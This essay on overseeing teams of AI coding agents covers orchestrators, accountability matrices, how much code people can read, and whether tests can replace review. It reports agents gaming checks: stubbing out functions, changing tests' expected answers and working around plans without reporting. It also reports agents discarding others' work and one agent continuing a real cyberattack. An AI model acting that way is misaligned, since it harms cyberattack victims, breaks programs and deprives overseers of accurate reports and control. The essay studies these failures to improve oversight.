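Workers also have good reasons to stay within their roles. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that developers train agents to follow instructions closely, and that an agent can also cause harm by acting outside its task. Teams depend on this restraint to avoid conflicting edits. A safety lead is an exception to it, so it could break the program by overwriting another worker's code, even with good reason.

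### Tasks built around a conflict

One objection to both team studies is that the researchers designed the tasks to set profit against ethics. In Srinivasan and colleagues' news task, neither target could be met, even on its own. The test set had only 45 genuine articles, so any list of 50 contained at least 10% misinformation, twice the permitted share. The 50 most popular articles had about 4.3 million views, short of the 5 million target. The scores therefore show which goal an arrangement sacrifices when it can't meet both, but give little evidence of how often teams cause harm in ordinary programming.

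But in a task without any conflict, a single agent and a team might both meet every goal, which could hide the difference between them. Some of the failures also didn't depend on the conflict. The ranking code would have favoured misinformation even if genuine articles had been just as popular, and a team that never runs its complete program can miss any kind of harm.

Some evidence comes from outside these tasks. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent that reasoned that it should continue a real cyberattack and cited other agents' actions as justification. A single incident can't show that the agent would have stopped if it had worked alone.

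Another objection, raised in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), is that studies of this kind don't establish that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. Strictly speaking, Shen and colleagues therefore tested a weaker claim, that a model's behaviour when it works alone predicts its behaviour in a team. Companies rely on this claim when they test a model alone and then run it in a team, but it did not hold on either software task with several Claude models.

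## What people must still oversee

A person or a company still has to oversee a team of coding agents, because nobody can hold the orchestrator accountable if the team's program, for example, emails customers who have opted out. Giving an agent the title of safety lead, or adding one such as MoMoA's Overseer, doesn't change this. These agents are language models too, so they can't pay a fine or lose a job, and they may make the same mistakes as the workers.

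Oversight means being able to see what the agents did, judge whether it was right, and stop them, and also answering for the result. These parts depend on each other. A user who can't see that `find_overdue()` ignores the `no_email` field can't judge the function, and a user who sees this but doesn't know what the field means has no reason to stop the program. Someone who has to answer for the emails but can't see, judge or stop them takes the blame for something they couldn't control.

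### Speaking only to the orchestrator

Suppose the orchestrator tells the user that the reminders work and all tests pass. The user has a summary of the workers' summaries, and neither mentions the field, so the user can judge only whether the report sounds right. The user can still cancel the run at any time but has seen no reason to. Only the duty to answer for the result is unchanged, since customers will complain to the business whichever agent wrote the code.

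A person can keep more of these powers if the agents' work is recorded somewhere besides the orchestrator's messages. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026) describes how he runs Cindori, a Mac software company where he is the only employee. Each product has an orchestrator that writes no code. It gives tasks to workers and brings their questions to Groth, and another orchestrator above it sends him a digest every morning. But he can also open each worker's conversation, and GitHub, a website for storing and discussing code, holds the worker's task, branch and proposed change. When Groth first tried this in Codex, he often went into the workers' conversations himself because the orchestrators weren't good enough. He did better after switching to Claude Opus 5.5.

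People may not have time to read the record of what agents did. Groth's agents merged 662 changes to one product in five days, which is one every four and a half minutes over ten-hour working days. Another agent reviews changes before they merge, but Groth can't have judged many of them closely himself.

Stopping a run at the right moment also takes attention. Apache SkyWalking's *Agentic Vibe Coding in a Mature OSS Project* is a maintainer's account of replacing part of SkyWalking, an open-source program for monitoring other software. When Claude Code ran into a conflict with the plan, it improvised a way around it instead of reporting it. The maintainer learned to watch for this, and regularly cancelled the task, corrected the plan and started again. Someone who read only an orchestrator's messages would probably have learned of the problem after the worker had finished, if at all.

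### Reports from large projects

Several engineers have described projects much larger than those in the experiments. None of the four projects in this table had an orchestrating agent in charge, although agents directed other agents in parts of the Copilot project.

| Project | What coordinated the agents | Size and duration | Cost of model use |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler, written from scratch | A shared list of tasks | 100,000 lines in two weeks | Just under $20,000 |
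| Bun, moved from Zig to Rust | Scripts that one engineer monitored | 1,009,272 lines added in 11 days | About $165,000 |
| GitHub's Copilot runtime, moved from TypeScript to Rust | One engineer, with some agents directing others | Over 800,000 lines in 14.5 weeks | About $120,000 |
| SkyWalking's scripting engines, replaced | One maintainer using three coding tools | 77,000 lines changed in five weeks | Not stated |

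#### The C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment from early 2026 in which Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents on Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler that could compile Linux. An agent claimed a task by putting a text file in a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, Git forced one to choose another. After each task, the harness started a new session with an empty context. Willison called the project Anthropic's version of Cursor's FastRender, in which agents wrote a web browser.

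Carlini set the goal and a few features of the design, then spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. When he saw the agents repeat a mistake, he wrote a test for it. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he set up automatic checks that blocked such changes.

The lack of an orchestrator caused trouble when the agents tried to compile Linux. Until then, each agent could pick a different failing test, but compiling Linux was one huge task. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, for most of the files and the new compiler for only a random selection. If Linux then failed to run, the fault was in that selection, so each agent could look for different bugs in different files. In effect, a person had divided the work, which an orchestrator would otherwise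 have had to do.

The finished compiler built a working Linux for three processor families and passed 99% of most test suites. It still relied on GCC for one stage of booting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it compiled ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all its optimisation turned off. Willison (2026) reports that the compiler expert Chris Lattner read the code and was generally impressed. One point Willison took from the review is that design and stewardship become more important as AI automates coding.

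#### Bun

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Sumner (2026), explains that he wanted to get rid of recurring memory errors, many of which Rust's compiler rejects. For the rewrite, he used about 50 of Claude Code's scripted dynamic workflows, with up to 64 agents running at once.

Sumner began with a three-hour conversation with Claude, which wrote a guide to translating each pattern in the old code. He read the guide, then tested the process on 3 of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the translation and two reviewers looked for faults. The reviewers saw the change but not the author's reasoning. Another agent then made the corrections.

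Two minutes into the full run, agents began using Git commands that hid or discarded each other's unfinished work, and Sumner had to forbid these commands. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, the agents stubbed out functions that had errors and wrote suspiciously long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours. In both cases, he corrected the workflow and let the agents redo the code.

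Before merging the new version, he checked that the tests were really running and tried the program by hand. He merged it once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Users and developers have since found 19 bugs that the port introduced, all now fixed.

#### GitHub and Kiro

GitHub's Copilot runtime is the harness for its coding agents. Toub (2026) gives a first-hand account of the move to Rust in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*. Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, quotes Toub's explanation that every session has its own worktree and branch, whether it starts other sessions or another session started it. Fifteen such sessions worked on separate branches for one part of the runtime.

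GitHub promoted the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers this true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues built the connections to other languages and reviewed the work. Jovanović adds that no human read all 800,000 lines.

Sumner replaced all of Bun at once because he thought a gradual port would require a lot of temporary code. GitHub replaced its Copilot runtime piece by piece in 128 merged changes, and InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout. The gradual approach is easier to oversee because, if the project had gone badly halfway through, GitHub could have stopped and kept a working program with parts in each language. Still, the average change added over 6,000 lines, which is a lot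 for a colleague to review.

The developers of Kiro, an agentic coding product from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, use it on their own work. Kathy Kam, Kiro's head of engineering, tells Doerrfeld (2026) in *One engineer, 50 agents* that one engineer may have as many as 50 agents running. An orchestrating workflow handles planning, coding, review and repair, but the engineers decide beforehand how to split the work and write down shared conventions. Otherwise, Kam says, an agent produces code that suits its own task but causes problems for everyone else.

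### No comparison group

None of these engineers compared a single agent, a team with an orchestrator and a group of people on the same project. The reports show that such projects are possible, but they can't show whether 64 agents did better than 8, or which of Sumner's precautions were necessary. Engineers are also more likely to write up a project that worked.

Most of these sources have a commercial interest in coding agents. Carlini and Sumner work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025. GitHub sells Copilot, and AWS sells Kiro. The stated costs cover model use at list prices but not the engineers' time. Willison points out that Anthropic's employees don't have to pay for their tokens, so Sumner could afford more false starts than most people. SkyWalking's maintainer and Groth don't sell coding agents, but they too are judging their own work.

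Claims about time saved need particular caution. Sumner thinks the Bun port would have taken three engineers about a year, and Toub thinks a whole team would have needed a year or two. Díaz and colleagues cite a randomised trial by the research organisation METR, in which experienced developers with AI tools took 19% longer but believed they had been about 20% faster. That trial used much weaker tools from 2025, and the Bun port took only 11 days, so Sumner's estimate could be far too high and the port would still have saved time. But the trial shows that people can misjudge even whether AI tools speed up their work or slow it down.

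### How much code a person can read

Suppose a person can carefully read 300 lines of unfamiliar code an hour and keep this up for four hours a day. That is 1,200 lines a day. These rates are assumptions, and people's real speeds vary widely. If agents add L lines in D days and each person reads r lines a day, the number of readers needed to keep up is

N = L / (D × r)

For Bun, this gives 1,009,272 / (11 × 1,200), or about 76 people.

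| Project | Lines per day | Readers needed to keep up | Days for one reader to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkyWalking | 2,200 | 2 | 64 |
| C compiler | 7,100 | 6 | 83 |
| Copilot runtime | 7,900 | 7 | 667 |
| Bun | 91,800 | 76 | 841 |

The table counts calendar days, so the readers would have to work weekends. Even if they read three times as fast, Bun would still need 25 readers. At their peak, Sumner's agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, which is more than one person would read in a day.

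The same pressure appears in ordinary companies. Díaz and colleagues cite a report by the analytics firm Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers. Where developers adopted AI, they merged 98% more changes, but reviewing took 91% longer and defects per developer rose by 9%. These are correlations, and other changes at the same companies may partly explain them.

A person who can't read everything can read a sample. One reader working through all 11 days of the Bun port would cover 13,200 lines, or 1.3% of the total. If those lines were chosen at random, the chance of reaching a particular faulty line would also be 1.3%. But suppose the agents make the same mistake in k places. The chance of coming across at least one of them is

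1 − (1 − 0.013)ᵏ

With 200 places, it is about 93%. Sampling is therefore a good way to find bad habits, such as replacing broken functions with stubs, but it is likely to miss isolated errors. It suits Sumner's practice of correcting the workflow, because a habit that turns up in the sample probably affects many files that nobody has read.

### Where people can step in

The table uses mistakes from the invoicing program to compare reading the merged code with four other ways to use a person's time.

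| What the person does | A mistake this can catch | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Approves the contract | It gives amounts in euros when the user wanted cents | Code that breaks the contract |
| Reviews the plan | It adds tax before subtracting the discount | Changes that workers make later |
| Sets the tests | The program charges a tax of €0.20 instead of €20 | Cases that nobody thought to test |
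| Stops a run | A worker starts rewriting a module it doesn't own | Anything that happens while nobody is watching |
| Reads the merged code | A function returns the right answer only for the tested invoices | Anything in the code that nobody has time to read |

Contracts and plans take the least time to read because they are far shorter than the code. SkyWalking's maintainer reviewed Claude's plan before each major change and decided what the agents could alter. They could replace the internal machinery, but had to leave the commands, settings and names that users relied on unchanged. Hundreds of installations had dashboards and alerts built on these, which the agents couldn't see from the code.

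Workers often change an interface after the orchestrator has planned it, so a person who approves only the first version may be approving something the team later abandons. The harness could require new approval whenever a worker changes a part of the interface that affects users, and let workers decide on other changes among themselves.

Kam's team gives more attention to decisions that are harder to reverse. It calls a decision that is easy to undo a two-way door and one that is hard to undo a one-way door. Optional extensions to Kiro are two-way doors, so the team wants as many of them as possible. The way Kiro's memory works is a one-way door because users come to depend on it, so the engineers consider it more carefully.

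By this standard, the user of the invoicing program can safely leave the layout of the invoices to the agents but should look closely at the reminders, because nobody can unsend an email. A harness that holds the first batch of reminders until the user has seen the list of recipients would let the user stop it before any emails go out. The list should show the `no_email` field beside each name, so that the user can spot customers who have opted out without reading any code.

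### Who answers for the result

With many agents and several people on a project, it can be unclear who should have checked a particular piece of work. Ronanki (2025), in *Facilitating Trustworthy Human-Agent Collaboration in LLM-based Multi-Agent System oriented Software Engineering*, proposes settling this beforehand with a RACI matrix, a table that companies already use to divide responsibility among people. Each row is a task, and each person or agent has one of four roles:

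- Responsible: does the work.
- Accountable: delegates the work and checks the result before anyone marks it complete.
- Consulted: gives advice.
- Informed: hears about the progress but doesn't have to act.

Ronanki's main rule is that no agent may be responsible for a task unless at least one human is accountable for it. In his example of planning a software project, an agent writes descriptions of new features, which a business analyst must verify. Another agent then turns them into a list of work, which the product owner must verify. People still find out what customers want, and agents only advise them.

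Ronanki's rule requires a person to be accountable, even if a company also lists the orchestrator as accountable. A company might do so because an orchestrator delegates tasks and checks the results, which closely fits the definition. In the invoicing program, the storage worker would be responsible for `find_overdue()`, and the matrix would name the person who must check who receives the emails.

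However, the matrix doesn't limit the size of a task. If the whole port of Bun counts as one task, Sumner satisfies the rule by checking the final result, but if every file is a task, he has to check 1,448 results. A company could also make one person accountable for more changes than anyone could check, and the matrix would look the same. The example is hypothetical, and one of its three agents doesn't exist. Ronanki presents the framework as work in progress and has not yet tested it on real projects.

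An accountable person also needs something to check the work against. Díaz and colleagues argue that developers lack this when they chat with a coding agent and accept whatever seems to work. The developer submits the change under their own name without having written it, and the reasons for it remain in a conversation that few people keep. A reviewer has to guess the intention from the code. Under specification-driven development, the code, tests and documentation all derive from a written specification, so the reviewer can check whether the evidence shows that the program meets it.

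An approved specification makes the code easier to judge and clarifies who should answer for what. If the specification requires reminders to skip customers with `no_email` and the program emails them anyway, whoever accepted the code should have caught it. If the specification doesn't cover opting out, whoever approved it is at fault. But much of the reviewing then moves to the specification, and a long one written by an agent could be as hard to check as code.

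*How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor* (Nicholson, 2025), a report on an OpenAI event, describes the aim as keeping people fully accountable for every line that ships. With a million new lines in 11 days, people can't have read every one, so accountability has to mean that someone accepts the consequences of relying on other checks, which in practice are mostly tests.

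### Whether tests can replace reading

The argument for relying on tests is strongest for Bun. Its test suite made over a million checks on most systems, and no group of reviewers could check that much behaviour after every change. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they could run on both the old and new versions, and the agents didn't skip or delete any. The compiler also rejected many of the memory errors that had prompted the port, though it can't fully check the roughly 4% of the new code that Sumner's team marks as "unsafe".

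Kelley (2026) argues in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that passing the tests can't show that a million new lines are sound, because the old version of Bun passed the same tests and still had many bugs. Kelley created Zig, the language that Bun left behind, and was on bad terms with Sumner, but his argument about the tests doesn't depend on that, and it is right. He overstates when he calls the new lines unreviewed, since two agents reviewed each line and Sumner read a lot of the code himself.

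One of the 19 new bugs came from a line that checked the result of a function. In Zig, the function runs in every version of the program, but in Rust the agents used a kind of check that the compiler leaves out of the version for users, along with the function call inside it. The function also did necessary work, so leaving it out broke, in some cases, a tool that updates web pages during development. The Zig and Rust lines look almost identical, and a person comparing them could easily have missed the difference, as both reviewing agents did.

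The other bug cut the number of file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that real projects reached. An agent had put in a temporary number and never replaced it. About 60,000 tests did not reveal the bug, apparently because none used enough files. But a comment beside the number marked it as a stand-in, so anyone who reached that line would probably have noticed.

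Passing tests also doesn't show that a program gives the right answers for the right reasons. SkyWalking's maintainer found that Claude sometimes passed a test with a trick that worked only for that case, or with code that didn't fit the rest of the program and nobody could extend. Sometimes it changed a test's expected answer to match its own mistake. The maintainer had Codex look for such tests, and also ran more than 1,290 expressions through both the new engine and the old one, which the agents couldn't adjust, to compare the results.

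People can also check the tests themselves. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an add-on for Claude Code that updates old programs. A person approves the plan before any rewriting begins. After the rewrite, the add-on runs the old and new versions on the same inputs, then deliberately adds faults to the code to see whether the tests catch them. If the tests miss a fault, the person knows that passing them means little for that part of the program. This works only for faults that a person or agent has thought to plant.

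All four projects in the table had an unusually good standard to test against. Bun, Copilot and SkyWalking each had an earlier version to check the new one against, and the C compiler had GCC and ready-made test suites. In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely lists an extremely robust test suite among the conditions for repeating Sumner's success, along with an engineer who knows the code very well and a willingness to spend a lot on tokens. These projects are therefore weak evidence of how far tests can replace reading the code in a new program, where the agents may write the tests too.

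Security is harder still, because an attacker looks for program behaviour that its developers never considered. Carlini used to break into companies' software for a living, to find its weaknesses before criminals did. He writes that he worries about programmers releasing software they have never personally verified, even though his own tests made the compiler possible.

For the invoicing program, a user with one hour to spare should probably spend it on the tests and leave most of the code unread. They could check that a €100 invoice produces €20 of tax, that the expected answers come from the tax rules and not from the program, and that one test includes a customer with `no_email`. The user will add that last test only if they remember that some customers have opted out.
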